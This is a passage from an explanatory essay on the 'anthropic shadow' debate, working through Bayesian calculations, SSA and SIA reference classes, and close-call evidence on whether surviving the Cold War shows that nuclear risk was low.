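The reply, apparently Armstrong's, was to choose bets that Bob could lose. During the Cold War, someone could ask Bob to give up one unit of consumption now in return for a payment after the war, if he is still alive. If the least he would accept is two units, and he has no other reason to prefer the present, he thinks his chance of survival is about one half. After the war, he could bet on whether new evidence will show that the Cuban missile crisis was more or less dangerous than people thought.

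Another commenter imagined an all-knowing being that tossed a coin before the Cold War and gave the commenter a 25% chance of dying if it landed heads and a 75% chance if it landed tails. Looking back in 2018, the commenter would bet on heads at odds of up to three to one. Armstrong's bunker example gives the same odds, but in this version the war would have killed the person placing the bet.

### Two calculations from the same record

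A model in the 2010 paper shows how much depends on this choice. Ćirković and colleagues consider $N$ occasions on which a disaster might have happened. Each time, it happens with probability $\alpha$, and if it does, it wipes out humanity with probability $\beta$. Humanity therefore survives one occasion with probability $1-\alpha\beta$, and all $N$ with probability $(1-\alpha\beta)^N$. Suppose the historical record shows no disasters.

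If survival counts as evidence, the likelihood of this record is simply the chance that no disaster happened on any occasion:

$$L_1(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)^N.$$

This is highest for low values of $\alpha$. Take four occasions, and suppose that at first every value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 seems equally likely, so that its mean is $\tfrac12$. After four occasions without a disaster, the mean is

$$\frac{\int_0^1\alpha(1-\alpha)^4\,d\alpha}{\int_0^1(1-\alpha)^4\,d\alpha}=\frac{1/30}{1/5}=\frac16.$$

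If we take survival as given, we have to ask how probable an empty record is among survivors. This means dividing by the chance of surviving:

$$L_2(\alpha)=\frac{(1-\alpha)^N}{(1-\alpha\beta)^N}.$$

(The paper's equation 9 appears to have this normalising factor inverted.) When every disaster is fatal, $\beta$ is 1 and the expression equals 1 for every $\alpha$ below 1. We then learn nothing from the record, as the popular view of the Cold War holds, and the mean stays at $\tfrac12$.

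Both formulas are consistent with probability theory, but they need different priors. If the uniform prior describes what someone thought before taking survival into account, the calculation has to include survival. With $\beta=1$, updating first on humanity's survival of all four occasions lowers the mean to $\tfrac16$, and the empty record then changes nothing. Using $L_2$ with the original prior leaves survival out. A final mean of $\tfrac12$ is justified only if the uniform prior was already the right opinion for someone who knew that humanity had survived.

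The same thing happens when the record does contain disasters. In the earlier supervolcano example, each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone, and survivors found traces of an eruption on one planet in eleven. Suppose a single planet's long history shows disasters on one occasion in eleven, with the same lethality. The best-fitting value of $\alpha$ is one half if we take survival as given, but one in eleven, the observed frequency, if we count survival as evidence. Thomas explains that, in general, survival is evidence for a low rate, and this cancels the increase in the estimate that comes from taking survival as given.

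A commenter on Armstrong's first post of 2013 had already come close to this. The commenter imagined a catastrophe that might happen once every million years and that, when it happened, would end all life one time in ten. The probability that it happens in any million years is either 0.1 or 0.9, and both seem equally likely at first. The 2010 paper's warning is correct for people in the 0.9 world, whose records will tend to make it look safer than it is. But few such people will exist, because after fifty million years life has about a 60% chance of having survived in the 0.1 world and less than a 1% chance in the 0.9 world. Most observers who infer from their records that they live in the safer world are therefore right. The commenter added that once you know how many catastrophes happened, your existence gives no further information about their probability, because the chance of surviving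 that many is the same in both worlds.

The two calculations differ more when disasters are more likely to be fatal. With four occasions and no disasters on record, taking survival as given gives $\alpha$ a mean of about 0.35 if a disaster is 90% likely to be fatal, and 0.22 if it is 50% likely. Even a commenter on the 2018 post who held that survival is no evidence agreed that the shortage of large but non-fatal asteroid strikes is strong evidence that fatal ones are rare. The commenter thought nuclear weapons might be an exception, because there might be no non-fatal nuclear wars to learn from. But if a nuclear war had only a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, the mean would be 0.175 taking survival as given and 0.167 under the other calculation, so it would hardly matter which is right.

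## Later critics and defenders of anthropic shadow

People who distrust survival as evidence often compare it with survivorship bias, the mistake of treating survivors as typical of everyone who faced the same danger. Thomas argues that this comparison is misleading. In his example, David seeks out ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but David learns little about the diet from this, because he looked only for centenarians and would have found some even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet, even though no centenarian can have died of a heart attack at fifty.

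Similarly, if the woman with the six-inch net knows that someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, then its large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught one. Thomas concludes that what people should believe depends on all the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether they could easily have had different evidence.

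### The coin, the dog and the Martian

Neither version of David's study exactly matches our position, so Thomas builds up to our position through a series of cases. In the case he wants to settle, Jack belongs to the latest of $n$ generations on Earth. Before each generation there was an unknown chance $P$ of a supervolcanic eruption, and life had a known chance $q$ of surviving each eruption. Jack finds that eruptions came before a fraction $f$ of the generations. Thomas thinks that if $n$ is large, Jack should conclude that $P$ is close to $f$, just as he would estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from the fraction of heads in many tosses.

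The coin belongs to Jacob, who flips it $n$ times and gets heads a fraction $f$ of the time. His dog barks at heads with probability $1-q$, but this time she never barks. Her silence would normally suggest that there were few heads. But Jacob has already counted the heads, and the probability of silence given that count is

$$\Pr(\text{no bark}\mid F=f,\,P=p)=q^{fn}.$$

This is the same for every $p$, so the silence teaches Jacob nothing more about the coin.

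Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, so she would have been around to discover a fatal eruption on Earth. Thomas thinks she should reason about eruptions as Jacob does about heads. He then gives Jack and Jill the same facts about Earth, Mars and who lives there. The only relevant thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack. Given the shared facts, he is equally likely to be Jack or Jill whatever $P$ is, so learning that he is Jack can't favour one value of $P$ over another. The commenters who argued about Martian historians in 2014 disagreed about who should be surprised that Earth survived. On Thomas's view, humans and Martians should agree about how dangerous Earth's history was, whether or not they are surprised that it survived.

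The step from the dog to Jill is the most open to challenge because a fatal eruption, unlike barking, changes how many people exist. Suppose Jacob begins without knowing which person he is. Finding out that he is Jacob would then favour worlds with few people. So if the coin affected the population, he could not match his beliefs to its known chances both before and after finding out. Thomas would match them afterwards, when Jacob is in a normal situation, and not worry about what Jacob should think before he knows who he is. He expects this to be controversial. The alternative is also uncomfortable, because it makes every ordinary judgement about chance depend on how events affect the number of people who ever live.

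Thomas traces the 2010 paper's mistake to base-rate neglect, as when someone trusts a medical test without considering how common the disease is. The neglected base rate is the low value of $P$ that our survival already supports.

Thomas finds the same mistake in a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Humanity's survival for about 200,000 years is about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. Their correction for selection would remove this evidence completely if our species had needed all that time to produce anyone able to study its past. Thomas replies that surviving long enough to produce such people is also evidence of a low risk.

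### Playing the same game twice

Toby Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already reached much the same conclusion, using the example of catastrophes that might turn the sky green. Crisford's more persuasive example is Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. Jonas Moss, a commenter, at first argued that you have learned nothing about which gun you hold, because you could not have observed the other outcome.

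Crisford asked what each of them would do if they had to play again. Someone who has learned nothing may as well switch guns, while Crisford would keep the first. Before the game, a person who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a person who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they will fire the dangerous gun once. Moss agreed that the original approach looked incoherent, since it took existence for granted when learning about the guns but not when choosing one. Moss later withdrew the arguments.

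Christopher King made a more general argument on LessWrong in June 2023. King imagines a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to land on zero every time. Before each flip you state a probability $p$ that it will land on one, and your friend Timmy then gets

$$1000\left(1-(p-x)^2\right)$$

cookies, where $x$ is the result. If the coin lands on one, you die, but Timmy keeps the cookies. Suppose it has landed on zero seven times. Someone who thinks that survivors learn nothing still gives the fair coin a probability of one half, and so answers 25%. Ordinary updating gives 1 in 258. If you were planning before the first flip, you would want your later self to answer 1 in 258, because answering 25% would cost Timmy about 30 cookies on average on the next flip alone. King concludes that anyone who reasons by anthropic shadow should, by their own standards, decide to stop.

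The argument applies most directly to people who were alive before the danger. King conceded that it applies less directly to the Cold War for someone born in 1995, who could not have made plans in 1950. But to reject the argument for that reason, that person would have to think that survival became informative only when they were born, which King found very unnatural.

### How a reference class can create a shadow

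Jessica Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, found that SSA does not support anthropic shadow in a model with one inhabited world and two equally likely levels of risk. She had expected that it would, since SSA doesn't favour hypotheses merely because they contain more people. In her model, a Cold War ends in extinction 99% of the time if the risk is high and 10% of the time if it is low. A billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Before taking survival into account, SSA gives high risk a probability of 50% and SIA gives it 43.6%. After taking it into account, both give odds of 90 to 1 in favour of low risk.

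Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, explained in comments on Thomas's paper why the two rules converge. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe after the first period is either 50% or zero. People in the first period who use SSA give the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 60% because, as in the Doomsday Argument, a larger share of all observers live early if the world may end. Those who use SIA give it 50%. When no catastrophe comes, people using either rule update as they would on ordinary evidence, such as the absence of rain. The extra pessimism under SSA also disappears, because everyone now knows that the world lasted for two periods, and both rules give the dangerous hypothesis a probability of one third.

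Some of that pessimism may remain under SSA if there are many planets. Suppose many planets each have a nuclear rivalry, and all face the same risk of war, either 25% or 75%. The two hypotheses start out equally likely. War kills everyone on a planet. On planets that survive, as many people live after the danger as before it.

| Rule | Odds for the safer hypothesis before the danger | Odds after surviving it |
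|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1:1 | 3:1 |
| SSA, everyone in the reference class | 5:7 | 15:7 |
| SSA, only people after the danger in the reference class | none, as the class has no earlier members | 1:1 |

Under SIA, the safer hypothesis has three times as many people in our position, since 75% of planets survive instead of 25%. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the share of people who live after the danger is $0.75/1.75$, or three in seven, if the risk is low, and $0.25/1.25$, or one in five, if it is high. That gives a ratio of 15 to 7 in favor of low risk. Survival triples the odds, as in Armstrong's bunker, but before the danger they were 5 to 7. With only one planet, SSA would also start at 5 to 7 but would reach 3 to 1, because we would know the total population once that planet survived.

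Taylor says that adding worlds tends to shift SSA towards SIA-like conclusions. This holds if safe and dangerous planets exist side by side, because the total population is then the same whichever kind you live on. In the example above, all the planets share one risk, so adding planets moves SSA away from SIA. The gap between SSA and SIA is small if most people in the reference class lived before the danger. If a surviving planet has ten times as many people before the danger as after it, SSA gives about 2.9 to 1.

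Only the last row of the table produces the full shadow, because everyone in that reference class has survived the risk. Crisford objects that outside a simple model it is unclear whom to include. The class must contain people on other planets at the same point in history as us, which could be measured by the age of the planet, of its life or of its civilisation. Trammell did not know of anyone who had argued for such a class, and agreed that the 2010 paper does not seem to. On his reading, the paper's main point would apply equally to rain. If it has never rained, past frequency gives a probability of zero, which is too low if rain is possible at all, but each dry day should still lower your estimate of the chance of rain.

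### If some version of us always survives

Some critics of Armstrong's argument believed that our world has many quantum copies. If so, some version of humanity survives the Cold War whether the risk was 25% or 75%, and the existence of survivors is not evidence for either figure.

The premise is reasonable, but it concerns only whether anyone survives. In the many-planets example, some planet is practically certain to survive under either hypothesis, yet SIA still gives 3 to 1 in favor of low risk, because a given planet is three times as likely to survive if the risk is low. Defenders can reply, as in the 2014 thread's story of Earth and Pandora, that nobody picked out our planet in advance. But to reach even odds, they have to restrict the reference class to survivors. They also have to accept that if enough people play roulette with the same kind of gun, the survivors learn nothing about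 the gun from surviving, because some people would survive even the dangerous kind.

Quantum theory does not make survival in an improbable branch any more typical. A commenter on King's argument imagined you spending an hour in a sealed box with a radioactive nucleus whose decay would kill you. The nucleus has a half-life of one minute, so your chance of surviving is about one in a billion billion. On the many-worlds interpretation, a branch in which you walk out certainly exists, but its weight is equally tiny. The physicists who see you walk out should suspect that the device is faulty, and you should suspect the same if Thomas is right about Jack and Jill.

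Cosmologists' arguments for many universes treat our luck in existing as evidence, so nobody can consistently accept them and also hold that this luck is evidence of nothing. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) defends an inference from the existence of life to many actual histories, and acknowledges that this requires treating life as evidence instead of assuming it from the start. Crisford similarly argues that if our existence is never surprising, the life-friendly constants of physics can't support the idea of other universes.

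The nuclear fine-tuning argument, from a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, avoids this by assuming many worlds at the outset. It then relies on the record of close calls. One of its examples is from September 1980, when an explosion in an Arkansas missile silo threw out a nine-megaton warhead, which landed nearby without detonating. If four such incidents each had an even chance of causing a catastrophe, only one world in sixteen would escape all four. The essay supposes that 95% of worlds have had a nuclear catastrophe by 2020 and that each catastrophe leaves 5% of the population. If $X$ is the share of worlds with a catastrophe and $s$ is the share of people left in them, the share of people alive today who find no catastrophe in their past is

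$$\frac{1-X}{1-X+sX}.$$

With $X=0.95$ and $s=0.05$, this is about 51%. So even if 19 worlds in 20 had a catastrophe, a random person alive in the 2020s would probably live in a world without one.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks a high risk would make our position astonishing. But the essay also concludes that survival does not support a low risk, and that contradicts its own formula. If only half of worlds had a catastrophe, 95% of people would find none in their past. Finding none is therefore about 1.9 times as likely with $X$ at 0.5 as with $X$ at 0.95, which is weak evidence for the safer hypothesis. Under SIA the ratio is ten to one, because ten times as many worlds escape.

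### Wars that leave survivors

The evidence still counts in that calculation because some people survive the wars. Jeff Kaufman had emphasised this in 2013 in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*. He expected a war between the superpowers to kill billions and make large parts of the world uninhabitable, but he thought many people would survive and wondered how much they would have rebuilt.

In the many-planets example, suppose the reference class is everyone alive after the danger, including survivors of wars. If war kills everyone, finding no war doesn't favour either hypothesis. If a tenth of the population survives a war, the odds are about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the safer hypothesis, and if half survives, they are about 2.1 to 1. The odds approach 3 to 1 as the number of deaths falls towards zero. SIA gives 3 to 1 however many people survive.

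Defenders have tried to limit the effect by counting fewer of the survivors. One commenter on the nuclear fine-tuning essay argued that the reference class should include only people capable of thinking about anthropics. A war would hit cities with universities hardest, so it might halve the population but cut the number of scientists to a tenth. That would lower the ratio from 2.1 to 1.3. But the same argument could weaken the evidence from almost any event that closes universities, and the commenter gave no independent reason for restricting the class this way.

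Taylor also credits Michael Vassar with the argument that if nuclear wars were likely and people usually rebuilt afterwards, most observers might live after at least one of them. We should then expect to find evidence of past nuclear mass deaths, but we have found none.

Anatoly Karlin's *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (2025) applies anthropic shadow to the future instead of the Cold War. Karlin accepts that nuclear war was never a true existential risk, even at the height of the Cold War. He argues that worlds that survive the arrival of human-level AI will contain far more observers than worlds that don't, so we probably live in the past of one that survives. He infers that a disaster big enough to delay AI, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, may be more likely than it looks. He acknowledges that the theory could be false and cites Taylor's criticism in a footnote.

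The commenter Ape in the coat replied that this was belief in magic under a new name, and that few readers would take seriously a claim that God-given souls protect civilisation from extinction. avturchin answered that life on Earth has survived for about four billion years, although the planet came close to freezing over four times and to a runaway greenhouse effect four times. Ape in the coat thought that selection explained this no better than divine intervention would.

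Among many planets, selection can explain why observers find themselves on one with a lucky past, but it doesn't protect any planet in the future. Karlin's inference has trouble with its own assumption that we are random members of a class that includes all future observers. Under that assumption, a future full of people makes it surprising that we live so early, which counts against such a future. He needs later civilisations to remember or simulate enough people like us to make up for this. Even avturchin, who defended anthropic shadow, doubted the proposed mechanism. He thought a five-year delay would be far too short, and that the war would have to hold civilisation at about its present level for a thousand years to create enough observers.

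### What close calls add

Survival is weaker evidence against a moderate risk than against a high one. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight (2024) imagines someone in 1962 who thinks the Cuban missile crisis had a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war and expects about four such crises a century. Those estimates imply a risk of about 1% a year, which gives a 54% chance of 62 years without a nuclear war, so the lack of one since 1962 is little reason to abandon the estimate. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance would be only 4%.

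Close calls help to fill the gap, and people can use them as evidence whatever they think about anthropics, because a false alarm that ends peacefully leaves its witnesses alive. In the earlier example of planets with a 25% or 75% risk, 750 of every thousand survive if the risk is low and 250 if it is high. Suppose a record of close calls like ours turns up on one in ten survivors in the low-risk case and four in ten in the high-risk case. Then 75 planets have such a record if the risk is low, and 100 if it is high. With this evidence, all three approaches favour the dangerous hypothesis. The odds for the safer hypothesis fall from 3:1 to 3:4 under SIA, from 15:7 to 15:28 under SSA with everyone in the reference class, and from 1:1 to 1:4 under the version of SSA that produces the shadow.

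The factor of four is only an illustration, and historians could argue for a much smaller one. A long list of false alarms might mean that the warning systems were unreliable, or that officers were good at recognising mistakes. The factor also has to compare only planets that avoided war, since nobody is left to record a close call that ended in war.

The dispute about survival matters more for judging how likely a single close call was to end in war. If survival counts as evidence, the average estimate falls to about 8% after ten peaceful incidents, rather than the four disaster-free occasions considered earlier. If survival doesn't count as evidence and any war would have killed everyone, the estimate stays at one half, so the next false alarm would have an even chance of ending in war.
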